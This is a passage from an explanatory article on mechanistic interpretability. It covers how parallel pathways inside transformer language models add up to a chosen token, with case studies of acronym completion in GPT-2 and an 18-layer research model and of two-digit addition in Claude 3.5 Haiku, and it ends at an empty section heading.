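# Parallel pathways in language models: how separate computations combine to choose one output token

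## How separate computations add up to one token

A language model is a computer program that continues text one small piece, or token, at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and several computations inside the model usually contribute to the chosen token's score. One chain of internal steps may raise the scores of all words of a fitting type, while another, running at the same time from a different part of the prompt, may raise the scores of words connected with a person the prompt mentions. Such chains are called parallel pathways. Researchers study them in mechanistic interpretability, a field that examines and alters a trained neural network's internal activity to try to work out what the network calculates.

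Researchers know these pathways best from four tasks: spelling out an acronym, adding two numbers, recalling a fact and completing a sentence with the right person's name. All four involve the same parts of the model and the same arithmetic.

### The parts of the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 or more. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called the embedding, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use widely, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96.

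A layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. Each head has an attention pattern, a set of weights that determines how much it takes from each position. The MLP transforms the information within a single position using simple units called neurons. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads and one MLP.

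Most later work describes these parts in the way Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed. They treat the vector at each position as a running total, the residual stream. A layer reads the total, computes something and adds its result. Nothing is ever overwritten, though a later component can cancel an earlier one by adding its negative. At the end of the stack, then:

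final vector = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs

Textbooks usually present the attention heads of a layer as one block whose results go through a single large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix into one piece per head and adding the results gives exactly the same output, so the heads in a layer work independently of each other.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" multiplies out the calculation for a model with one layer of heads and no MLPs. The result is a sum in which each term is a complete path from an input token to the output scores. One path bypasses the heads and uses only the current token, which is enough to predict "Obama" after "Barack". Each head adds another path, and in a two-layer model some paths run through one head and then another. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay"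 must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it cannot represent the combination of all three words. The paper mostly leaves out MLPs and ignores a rescaling step called normalisation, so a full-size model does not separate into paths this neatly.

### From contributions to a probability

After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a fixed direction for each token in the vocabulary. The result is that token's logit, its raw score. The final vector is a sum, so the logit is one too:

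logit(t) = b(t) + (w(t)·c₁ + w(t)·c₂ + … + w(t)·cₙ) / σ

Here c₁ to cₙ are the embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs, w(t) is the direction for token t, and b(t) is a constant. The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Each term w(t)·c / σ is one component's contribution to token t, sometimes called its vote. Researchers call this way of calculating contributions direct logit attribution.

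The σ comes from normalisation. Before the final comparison, the model subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, σ. The subtraction can be included in w(t), but the division cannot, because σ depends on every component, so removing one changes the size of all the other contributions. Researchers therefore hold σ at the value it had in the unaltered run. The contributions then add up exactly to the logit, though each only approximates the effect of removing its component. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the error in this approximation averages about 49% of the true direct effect for the heads of GPT-2 small. The error disappears in a version of the model fine-tuned to run without normalisation.

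A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities:

p(t) = e^logit(t) / (sum of e^logit(s) over all tokens s)

The effect of a contribution is easiest to see in odds, the probability of a token divided by the probability of everything else. The denominator drops out:

odds(t) = e^logit(t) / (sum of e^logit(s) over all tokens s other than t)

If a pathway adds d to the logit of t and leaves the other logits unchanged, it multiplies the top of this fraction by e^d without changing the bottom, so the odds of t are also multiplied by e^d. A contribution of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and a contribution of 5 by about 148, while a contribution of −2 divides them by about 7.4. Adding the same amount to every token's logit doesn't change the odds, because they depend only on the differences between t's logit and the others.

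### An invented example

Suppose a model has to choose a number from 0 to 99, and every logit starts at zero, so each number has a 1% probability. These figures are made up, and real models are more complicated. A last-digit pathway adds 5 to the logits of the ten numbers that end in 5. A size pathway adds 5 to the logits of the ten numbers from 88 to 97.

With the last-digit pathway alone, ten numbers tie for the highest probability. Each has a weight of e^5, about 148, and the other 90 numbers have a weight of 1, so 95 gets 148 / (1,484 + 90), or about 9%. The size pathway alone also gives 95 about 9%. When the two pathways are combined, 95 is the only number that both favor, so its logit is 10 and its weight is about 22,026. The 18 numbers that only one pathway favors have a weight of about 148 each, and the other 81 have a weight of 1. The probability of 95 is therefore 22,026 / 24,779,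 or about 89%.

Neither pathway singles out 95 on its own, but their sum does. Researchers call this effect constructive interference, after waves that reinforce each other where their crests meet. Strength alone would not produce this effect, as a few variations on the example show.

| Pathways at work | Logit of 95 | Probability of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Last-digit pathway alone | 5 | 9.4% |
| Last-digit pathway alone, at twice the strength | 10 | 10.0% |
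| Last-digit and size pathways | 10 | 88.9% |
| The same two, plus a copy of the last-digit pathway | 15 | 94.2% |
| The same two, plus a pathway that takes 2 off the logit of 95 | 8 | 52.0% |

Doubling the last-digit pathway raises the logit for 95 as high as the two pathways do together, but the probability of 95 barely changes because the logits for 5, 15, 25 and the other numbers ending in 5 rise too.

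### Complementary, redundant and opposing pathways

The last-digit and size pathways each determine a different part of the answer, and the model needs both. Removing either one lowers the probability of 95 from 89% to 9%, the same as each of nine other candidates.

Redundant pathways favour the same answer, so one can often stand in for another. In the example, removing either the last-digit pathway or its copy lowers the probability of 95 only from 94% to 89%, even though each adds as much to the logit as the size pathway does. Removing both lowers it to 9%. An experimenter who removes one pathway at a time would therefore conclude that the last digit hardly matters.

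An opposing pathway lowers the logit of the answer that the model gives. The one in the table lowers the probability of 95 from 89% to 52%, so removing it makes the model more confident. Real models have such pathways, including some of the heads that complete names.

Not every sum of contributions counts as an additive mechanism. The formula for the logit holds for any transformer on any prompt, including one where a single head does all the work, so a stricter test is needed. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, set three conditions for saying that a model produces an output additively:

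1. Several components each contribute directly and positively to the correct logit, measured relative to the average logit.
2. The components differ in kind, meaning that they spread their contributions over the possible outputs in meaningfully different ways.
3. The contributions interfere constructively on the correct answer, even if some component taken alone would put another answer first.

The second condition excludes a model that becomes more confident only by adding the same contribution twice. Under this definition, the complementary pair in the example is additive, while the copied pathway does not count toward additivity. The third condition, as worded, allows a component that would produce the correct answer alone, but when Chughtai and colleagues apply it, they describe each component as insufficient on its own.

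The paper gives the example of a model that has to say whether a number is divisible by 6. The model could memorise the multiples of 6, which would not be additive. Or one circuit could add 1 to the logit for "true" when the number is even, another could add 1 when it is divisible by 3, and a constant could subtract 1.5. The model would then answer "true" for 12, which scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and "false" for 4 and 9, which each score −0.5. The paper itself studies factual recall and reports four mechanisms that add up in this way.

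Chughtai and colleagues speculate, plausibly, that training produces this arrangement because it is easier for a model to add up evidence from several shallow circuits than to build one deep circuit with many sequential steps. Softmax also limits the effect of the partial support these circuits give to wrong answers. In the example, the 18 half-right numbers each have a logit of 5, far above the remaining numbers, but each gets only about 0.6% of the probability because 95 has a logit of 10.

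### What "independent" can mean

Papers often describe parallel pathways as independent, which can mean at least three things: the pathways start from separate inputs, they run through separate components, or each works the same when the other is removed. Establishing the third requires an experiment.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes two pathways that contribute to the same output token in an 18-layer research model at the AI company Anthropic. Given the words "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model answers "basketball" with 65% confidence. One pathway starts from the name and the other from "plays" and "sport". Suppressing the internal activity for either pathway had a large effect on the logit for "basketball" and a comparatively small effect on the other pathway's activity. This result doesn't show that the pathways are fully independent.

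Some of the heads in the factual-recall study read both the name of the subject and the words of the question, so a single component carries contributions from two separate inputs. Different sets of connections can also do the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections that could pick the right name in a sentence with every other connection set to zero, and their search penalised overlap with sets it had already found. Two of the sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each did the task perfectly but shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. Earlier work had found backup heads that stay mostly idle until someone removes the main ones, whereas Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that the redundancy they found is present in normal operation.

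Another of the results complicates this reading. When the researchers removed only the first set, accuracy dropped to 46%, about chance for a choice between two names, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections were still in place. The 96 shared connections may matter a great deal, or the many other connections still running may have interfered (the search also favoured sets whose removal would lower accuracy). In either case, although the two mechanisms share few connections, they are not independent in the sense that each keeps working when the other is removed.

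### Pathways that join before the output

Pathways can also combine inside the model, where their effects may not simply add. Suppose a unit in a late layer activates only if its total input exceeds 7, and two pathways each deliver 5. Neither pathway alone activates the unit, but together they deliver 10, so it activates and writes the answer into the residual stream. A measurement at the output then shows a single contribution from the late unit, without separate contributions from the two pathways that activated it.

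Ameisen and colleagues find both arrangements on the same prompt. When their model completes an acronym with "DAG", the pathways from the individual words affect the logit directly and also feed a late unit specific to "DAG", which affects the logit too. Pathways can also interact through attention. Elhage and colleagues show that the output of an early head can change where a later head attends, so that one pathway alters the route of another without adding to its content.

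### Features and attribution graphs

To follow pathways this closely, researchers need smaller units than whole heads and MLPs, which do many unrelated jobs. Single neurons also tend to respond to a mixture of things. Many studies therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the model's activity that respond to one recognisable property, such as the word "digital" or a sum that ends in 5.

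Ameisen and colleagues get their features from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the language model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and becomes active if its input passes a threshold. An active feature then adds to the imitated MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards close imitation and penalises having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on an average token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's 2024 model, has 30 million, of which about 235 are active.

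When the transcoder replaced the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of a set of test prompts, chosen to leave out very easy ones. For any one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct this by adding back what the transcoder misses as error terms. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation scale at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original outputs on that prompt, though it may compute them differently.

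With those parts frozen, the total input to each feature is a plain sum, just as the logit is. Researchers can therefore draw an attribution graph, a diagram of what influenced what on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The value of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activity multiplied by a fixed weight, and the values of all the arrows into a feature add up to its input. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then group features with the same role into supernodes by hand. For example, three features on the acronym prompt respond to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, matters there.

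A graph built with frozen attention doesn't explain why heads attend where they do. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally". It omits the interesting part of the computation, which is that heads attended to the earlier "Sally" because it also followed "Aunt".

### Ablation and inhibition

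Such a graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by interfering with the model and seeing what changes. Ablation removes a component's output by setting it to zero or replacing it with a neutral value, such as its output on a slightly different prompt. Inhibition pushes a feature below zero, often to the negative of its original value.

Ameisen and colleagues mostly use inhibition, because setting features to zero often fails to change the model's answer. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so the rest still works when the features are zeroed. Inhibition compensates by pushing harder, so it does more than remove a pathway's contribution. In the invented example, ablating the last-digit pathway leaves 95 with a probability of 9%. Inhibiting it subtracts 5 from the score of every number that ends in 5, and the probability of 95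 drops to about 0.07%, well below the 1% it had before any pathway acted. A large effect from inhibition therefore shows that a pathway can change the answer, but not how much it was contributing before the intervention.

Part of the agreement between graph and experiment is also nearly guaranteed. If attention stays frozen during the test too, inhibiting a feature will almost certainly weaken the features it feeds directly, because the same weights produce both the arrow and the result. The test is informative because it shows whether the effect also reaches later features and the output as the graph predicts.

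The effect of removing a pathway depends on how it combines with the others. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the ways components feed a common receiver into three logic gates. With an AND gate, removing any one input ends the receiver's effect. With an OR gate, the effect lasts until all the inputs are removed. With an ADDER gate, each removal weakens the effect. The usual experiment starts from a normal run and corrupts one input at a time, so it can miss OR gates because the remaining input maintains the effect. The opposite experiment starts from a corrupted run and restores one input at a time. It finds OR gates but can miss AND gates, where restoring one input has no effect. Using both experiments, they found that OR gates typically join backup routes for the same function, while AND gates join routes for different functions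 that are all necessary. These closely resemble redundant and complementary pathways, respectively.

The match is inexact because the kind of gate can depend on what the experimenter measures. In the invented example, the two pathways act as an ADDER on the logit of the token "95", since each adds 5 and together they add 10. Measured by the token's probability, they look much more like an AND gate, since either pathway alone gives 9% and both together give 89%. The copied last-digit pathway also adds 5 to the logit, but measured by probability it looks like one side of an OR gate.

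## Acronyms: each word supplies a letter

GPT-2 small can form an acronym from a name it has almost certainly never seen. After "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", it should continue with W, V and Z. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) traced this ability to a circuit of eight attention heads, about 5% of the model's 144. A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out a task.

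The model predicts these acronyms one letter at a time. The researchers built 800 prompts from nouns that GPT-2 splits into a capital letter (with the space before it) and the rest of the word, as when "Cane" becomes " C" and "ane". Only 381 of the 6,775 common nouns on their list split this way. The researchers chose combinations that spell rare acronyms because the model might have memorized familiar ones such as CPU. Made-up words gave the same results.

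They scored the model by taking the logit of the correct letter and subtracting the highest logit among the other capital letters. The average difference was 2.22, which makes the correct letter about nine times as probable as the most likely of the others.

### The heads that copy the letter

In the prompt "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", the next letter should be L. García-Carrasco and colleagues changed "Lender" to "Tandem", ran the model on the new prompt, and saved the output of every component. They then ran the original prompt and swapped in one saved output at a time, a method called activation patching. If a swap lowers the score for L, that component was carrying information about the word "Lender".

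They first swapped the whole residual stream at one position. In the early layers, swapping it at the capital letter of "Lender" lowered the score by as much as 5. From layer 8 on, the sensitive position was the last token, K, where the model makes its prediction. Attention heads in those layers must therefore carry the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, because only they can move information between positions.

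Four heads mattered for all three letters: 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4. (Head 8.11 is head 11 in layer 8, counting from zero.) When the model is about to write a letter, these heads attend from the last token to the capital letter of the matching word, and 8.11 does so most clearly. The researchers call them letter mover heads. Patching the MLPs had no relevant effect.

García-Carrasco and colleagues examined the heads' weights, without running any prompts, to find out what the heads copy. Each head has a fixed matrix that converts whatever it attends to into what it adds to the residual stream. They passed the embedding of every capital letter through this matrix and turned the results into a grid of logits, with the letter the head attends to on one axis and the letters it promotes on the other. A head that copied perfectly would produce a bright diagonal line.

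The diagonal is faint for head 8.11 alone. It becomes clear when the researchers add up the grids of all four letter movers, provided the letters have a space before them, as they do at the start of a word. This may be because each head slightly raises the correct letter along with various wrong ones. If the wrong letters differ from head to head, adding the grids strengthens only the correct letter.

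The faint diagonal may understate what head 8.11 does on a real prompt. The calculation uses raw embeddings, but 8.11 reads a residual stream that eight earlier layers have changed. On the actual prompts, 8.11 raised the logit of the correct letter more when it attended more to that letter in the word.

### How the heads find the right word

Copying helps only if the heads attend to the right word. To find that word for the second and third letters, the model relies mainly on the letters it has already written. Replacing "CK" with "BJ" in the example and patching the last position lowered the score considerably.

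The same information also arrives by a weaker route. Heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11, which tend to attend to the previous token, pass each word's capital letter to the next word, and heads 5.8, 8.11 and 10.10 then carry it to the last position. Two of these six heads are also letter movers, and the other four are the remaining heads in the circuit. Changing the earlier words while leaving "CK" in place did less damage than changing the letters, probably because the model could still read the letters. The two routes are redundant pathways, but they give the letter movers a position to attend to rather than a letter to copy.

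When GPT-2 predicts the first letter, it has no earlier letters to go by, so it needs another sign of which word comes first. The model adds a vector to each token's embedding to mark its position, but swapping these vectors between the first and third capital letters barely changed where the letter movers attended.

García-Carrasco and colleagues found a less direct signal: the amount of attention a token gives to the marker at the start of the text is a rough measure of the token's position. An attention head can only look backwards, so an early token has few others to attend to and usually gives the marker more of its attention. Swapping these amounts between the first and third capital letters had a much larger effect, especially on the first letter of the acronym. When they swapped both the position vectors and the attention amounts, head 8.11 on average favoured the third word's letter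 instead of the first's. Swaps between neighbouring words had little effect.

### Whether eight heads are enough

García-Carrasco and colleagues then tested whether the circuit could do the task by itself. They replaced every head's output with its average over the dataset, which removes information specific to the prompt, and then restored the circuit's eight heads one at a time. With no heads restored, the score was negative, meaning that a wrong letter ranked above the correct one. For the third letter, restoring head 8.11 alone raised the score from about −1 to about 2. With all eight heads restored, the model did as well as the intact model or slightly better.

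The slight improvement suggests that some of the missing heads normally work against the correct letter. The position experiment also hints at this, since disrupting certain heads raised the score. The researchers suspect that these heads write in the opposite direction to keep the model from becoming overconfident, but did not investigate further.

A follow-up paper, *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024), proposes a way to find the heads responsible when the model gets an acronym wrong. An automated search alters chosen parts of a prompt until the model picks the wrong letter. The researchers then calculate each head's contribution to the logits on those prompts. A head with a large negative contribution is pushing the model toward the error. This is a useful check because a circuit identified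 from average performance could still contain heads that fail on particular letters.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) offer a way to test whether the four letter movers are copies of one another. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model. The researchers swapped weights between every pair of heads in the circuit, handling the weights that determine where a head attends separately from those that determine what it writes. They then measured how much the next-token probabilities changed over 40 prompts.

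From these measurements they calculated a silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when heads resemble their own group more than other groups. The three groups in the original acronym study scored 0.16, compared with an average of −0.18 for random groupings. The heads within the original groups are therefore similar, but only loosely. The best grouping from many runs of automated systems scored 0.30, but the systems averaged about zero. The score also covers the whole circuit, so it doesn't show how similar the four letter movers are to each other.

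### Three letters in one token

García-Carrasco and colleagues chose acronyms that GPT-2's tokenizer splits into single letters, so GPT-2 predicts them one letter at a time. Ameisen and colleagues studied a harder case in their 18-layer research model. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the fictional acronym with "DAG", which is a single token, so it has to choose all three letters at once. (The token is actually "dag", because this tokenizer marks capitals with a separate "Caps Lock" token.)

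The attribution graph for this prompt has three main paths, one from each of the words that supply a letter:

- Features that respond to "Digital" activate "say D_" features, which promote tokens that start with D.
- Features that respond to "Analytics" activate a "say _A" feature, which promotes tokens with A in the next place.
- Features that respond to "Group" activate features that promote tokens with G in its place.

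The paths start to merge before the output. The "say DA_" features depend on both "Digital" and "Analytics", and the "say DAG" features promote the complete token. Both groups also have direct arrows to the "DAG" logit, as do the features for the words themselves. The direct arrows from the word features represent information that attention heads carry to the last position and that affects the output without passing through any further features. "Digital" thus supports the answer both directly and through the "say D_" features and the features for longer combinations.

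Two further groups also raise the logit of "DAG". One represents being in an acronym, and the other represents following an N at the start of an acronym.

"National" has very little influence in the graph, which makes sense because its letter is already written. Ameisen and colleagues hypothesise that the word mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph cannot show because it takes the attention patterns as given. This is plausible because in GPT-2 the previous word and its letter help steer the letter movers to the next word. "National" and N could do the same for "Digital", though nobody has shown that the 18-layer model works this way.

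### Inhibiting one word at a time

Ameisen and colleagues tested these paths by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting each feature to the negative of its original value. They kept the attention patterns fixed and measured the logits and the activity of the other groups.

Inhibiting the features for a word suppressed the features for its letter, as the graph predicts. Inhibiting the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the "say DA_" features. The second result is more informative because fixed attention nearly guarantees the direct effects, but not this indirect one.

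An intervention on these features has to cover a range of layers, and for each group the researchers chose the range that lowered the logit most. The measured effects are therefore closer to the largest effect each group can have than to a typical one, so the effect sizes are a poor guide to which word matters most.

The evidence for the intermediate steps is weaker. Inhibiting "say _A" or "say DA_" at the usual strength had only a minor effect on the logit of "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues point out that the "say _A" group contains one feature, while "say D_" contains six, and that "say _A" affects the output mostly through "say DA_". Inhibiting "say _A" five times as strongly did have an effect.

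Inhibiting a feature doesn't show how much it was contributing beforehand. These features are never negative in normal operation, so −5 times the original value is far outside their usual range. The A may also reach the output in other ways, such as the direct path from "Analytics".

### Where the Analytics path runs

In the graph, the "Analytics" features affect the output mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are all in layer 13 or later. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by inhibiting each "Analytics" feature from layer 1 up to a given layer, and varying that final layer.

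The researchers hold the MLP outputs in the chosen range of layers at their original values, except for the change they make to the inhibited feature's own output. Later features inside the range therefore cannot pass on the effect of the intervention. If the range stops before layer 13, the letter features can still react and the full effect reaches the output. As the range extends through layer 13 and beyond, it blocks more of the indirect path.

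The researchers therefore expected the effect on the logit to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range approached the final layer. They attribute the decrease to this blocking. If "Analytics" acted only through its direct path, blocking the later features would make no difference. The sweep is so far better evidence for the indirect path than the weak effects of inhibiting "say _A" and "say DA_". But it doesn't show how much each of those groups contributes, and the researchers again had to use a large inhibition strength.

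### Copies of a vote and parts of an answer

In both models, each word supplies a letter. GPT-2's four letter movers all promote the same letter at a given step, while in the 18-layer model, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" promote different parts of the same token.

Suppose four heads each add 2 to the logit of the correct letter, while the logits of the other 25 letters stay at zero. The correct letter then has a probability of about 99%. Removing one head lowers this to 94%. Removing three lowers it to 23%, but the correct letter is still the most likely.

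Now suppose the vocabulary contains every combination of three letters, and each of the three words adds 6 to all the tokens that have its letter in the right place. "DAG" gets a total of 18, which gives it a probability of about 83%. Removing the vote from "Analytics" also lowers that total by 6, but this time it leaves "DAG" tied with "DBG", "DCG" and 23 other tokens at about 3.4% each. The other two votes are as strong as before, but they don't depend on the middle letter.

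In the same example, tokens such as "DAB" match two of the three letters and therefore score 12. When all three words contribute, their separate effects could produce "DAG" without a "say DAG" feature, since they give it a probability of 83%. A feature that adds just 3 to the score of "DAG" alone raises that probability to 99%.

Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive only if its contributions differ in kind. The DAG paths look like a good example. GPT-2's letter movers mostly don't qualify, since they favour the same letter. They also aren't simply backups for each other, because patching any one of the four lowered the score, so the others did not fully make up for it.

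MLPs hardly matter in the GPT-2 task, but they play a larger role in the 18-layer model. There, attention heads bring in information about each word, and the MLPs at the last position amplify it into features such as "say _A". The difference in tokens may explain this, since writing L after reading the L in "Lender" only requires copying, while a feature for "DAG" has to respond to several letters together. But the models and the research methods also differ in other ways, so this explanation is a guess.

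### What the graph leaves out

The DAG graph shows "Digital" promoting tokens that start with D and "Analytics" promoting tokens with A as the second letter, but it doesn't show how the model determines the order of the letters. In GPT-2, this depends largely on where the attention heads attend. If the same is true of the 18-layer model, its graph is missing a central part of the computation.

The simplified diagram also leaves out much of the full graph, including features the researchers considered necessary but uninteresting. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour such diagrams explain. The error terms have no arrows leading into them, so any path traced backwards stops when it reaches one.

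The groups depend on human judgement. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) partly checked such judgements in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, using 15 hand-annotated graphs for Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. A language model wrote a description of each group, then used it to pick out the texts that activate the group's features. It was right 82% of the time for the human groups and 55% for random ones, with 50% expected by chance. It did about as well on groups made by another language model as on the human ones.

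Hand-made groups therefore tend to have a recognisable theme. The test doesn't establish that their members play the same role in the computation, which is what matters for "say D_" or "say _A". Patel and colleagues also found that their automated labels were too coarse to capture the known structure of arithmetic prompts. Automated labels might also be too coarse to capture the place of a letter within a token.

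### Acronym features in open models

Since 2025, several groups have reproduced the attribution graph method on models that anyone can download. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) provides software that can build these graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reviews early results, including features that track the letters in a word. Some respond to words that begin with A, and others to words that contain an i. These features appear especially often with acronyms and rhymes.

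These features often fit the task only roughly. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to use features for words that end in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es", along with features for the rhyme itself. Lindsey and colleagues are unsure whether the models really combine several imperfect rules or whether training the transcoder split one rule into pieces. The same doubt applies to the DAG graph, where the six "say D_" features could be six separate contributions or fragments of a single one. Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the whole group at once, which cannot distinguish between the two.

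This work supports the general idea that models represent individual letters of a word when they need them. Lindsey and colleagues describe the letter features but don't report what happens to an acronym when researchers inhibit one word at a time, so their work doesn't replicate the DAG experiments. The evidence that each word determines a different letter of one token still comes mainly from one prompt in one model.

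Newer tools could at least test the hypothesis about "National". Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention (OpenMOSS)* describes an extension that adds attention to the graph and traces what determines which tokens the model attends to. The extension is available for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. If "National" guides attention in a model like this one, a graph for a similar acronym should contain a path from that word to the model's attention to "Digital".

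## Adding 36 and 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by computing the sum's last digit and approximate size separately, then combining the two. The 18-layer model completes "DAG" in a similar way, with each word determining a different letter of one token. The sum 95 is also a single token, so Haiku has to choose both digits at once.

Ameisen and colleagues traced this calculation on the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They included "calc:" because the 18-layer model adds much better with it. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't need the prefix, but they kept it to compare the two models. The graphs for both models have the same structure, but the patterns are clearer in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

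### Plotting features over 10,000 problems

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at texts that activate it, but this method alone led Ameisen and colleagues to several wrong labels. Addition allows a more thorough check because there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99. The researchers ran all of these problems and recorded each feature's activity on the "=" token. They drew the results for each feature as an operand plot, a 100-by-100 grid with one cell per problem. The plot completely describes the feature's behaviour on these problems.

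The shape in the plot shows what the feature responds to. A feature that depends on only one of the two numbers produces a horizontal or vertical stripe. A feature that depends on the sum produces a diagonal line, since problems with the same sum, such as 35 + 60 and 36 + 59, lie along a diagonal. A feature for one particular pair of numbers produces an isolated point. The pattern repeats every ten cells if only the last digits matter, and is smeared if the feature responds to approximate values.

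Three kinds of feature perform most of the computation on the "=" token. In their labels, an underscore stands for any digit and ~ means "approximately".

| Kind of feature | Examples for 36 + 59 | Depends on | Shape in the operand plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | "add _9", "add ~57" | One of the two numbers | Stripes |
| Lookup table | "_6 + _9", "~36 + ~60" | A combination of both numbers | Points, repeated or smeared |
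| Sum | "sum = _5", "sum ~92", "sum = _95" | The sum | Diagonal lines or bands |

### Three paths to one sum

On the tokens 36 and 59, early features respond to the exact number, its last digit, and its approximate size. For example, one feature is active for any number near 30. Attention heads then carry this information to the "=" token, where most of the computation takes place.

The ones-digit path uses only the last digits. A feature for numbers ending in 9 activates "add _9". That feature and the 6 from the first number activate the lookup feature "_6 + _9", which activates "sum = _5".

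The low-precision path estimates the size of the sum. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes an "add ~57" feature that feeds the lookup feature "~36 + ~60", which feeds "sum ~92". The numbers in these labels don't have to match exactly because the labels describe smeared patches in the operand plots.

Ameisen and colleagues also distinguish a middle path of moderate precision. The features that track size vary in precision. The graph contains both "~36 + ~60" and a looser "~40 + ~50", for example. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes only one path for the rough size and another for the last digit. The researchers grouped and labelled the features by hand, so the number of size paths depends partly on their judgement.

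The paths feed into the "sum = _95" features, which respond to sums whose last two digits are 95. These features and the earlier ones then raise the logit of "95".

The estimate of 92 is off by 3, but it's close enough to identify the sum. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and 95 is the nearest one to 92. In general, a correct last digit and an estimate off by less than 5 are enough to identify the sum. The invented example with a last-digit pathway and a size pathway worked the same way.

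None of the groups in the simplified graph represents a carried 1. The method taught in school needs a carry because adding the tens digits 3 and 5 gives only 8, which has to be corrected to 9. The model may not need one, because features such as "~36" and "~60" depend on the size of the whole number, so their combined estimate already includes what the last digits contribute.

### Why the model needs lookup features

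The lookup features may seem like an unnecessary step between the two numbers and their sum. They are there because of how features and neurons work: each adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a feature on the "=" token receives one input that depends on the first number, a, and another that depends on the second, b. Its total input is then

total(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

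where u and v can be any functions and c is a constant. (This assumes that the attention patterns and the normalisation scale are the same for every problem.)

A feature that recognises sums of 5 would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But for any choice of u, v and c,

total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

because both sides contain u(1), u(2), v(3), v(4) and two copies of c. If both totals on the left exceed the threshold, their sum is more than twice the threshold. The sum on the right is the same, so at least one of its totals must exceed the threshold too. The feature would therefore also respond to 1 + 3, which is 4, or to 2 + 4, which is 6.

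Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. In an operand plot, the four problems are the corners of a rectangle, and a feature that is active at two opposite corners must also be active at a third. A single step therefore cannot produce a diagonal line.

It also rules out a diagonal band, so the size paths need lookup features too. A feature for sums near 92 would have to respond to both 30 + 62 and 62 + 30. If it were computed in one step, it would also respond to 30 + 30 (60) or 62 + 62 (124).

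An intermediate step solves the problem. Suppose a lookup feature becomes active only when its input exceeds 7. It receives 5 if the first number is 1, another 5 if the second number is 4, and nothing otherwise. It gets 10 for 1 + 4 but only 5 for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it responds only to 1 + 4. A second lookup feature can do the same for 2 + 3. A sum feature that becomes active when either lookup feature does will then respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

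For last digits, the lookup features amount to a memorised addition table. Ignoring order, five pairs of digits give a sum ending in 5: 0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, and 7 and 8. Ameisen and colleagues found matching weights between features, with "say a number ending in 5" features receiving input from "6 + 9", "7 + 8" and similar features.

This check of the weights doesn't depend on any single prompt. However, millions of features share the residual stream, so many pairs have large weights between them that have no effect on what the model does, because the two features are never active together. To exclude these weights, the researchers kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems. Most of the remaining connections made sense given the operand plots. The same general pattern of add, lookup and sum features therefore holds across two-digit addition, although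 the researchers tested its causal role in detail on only a few prompts.

### Inhibiting one path at a time

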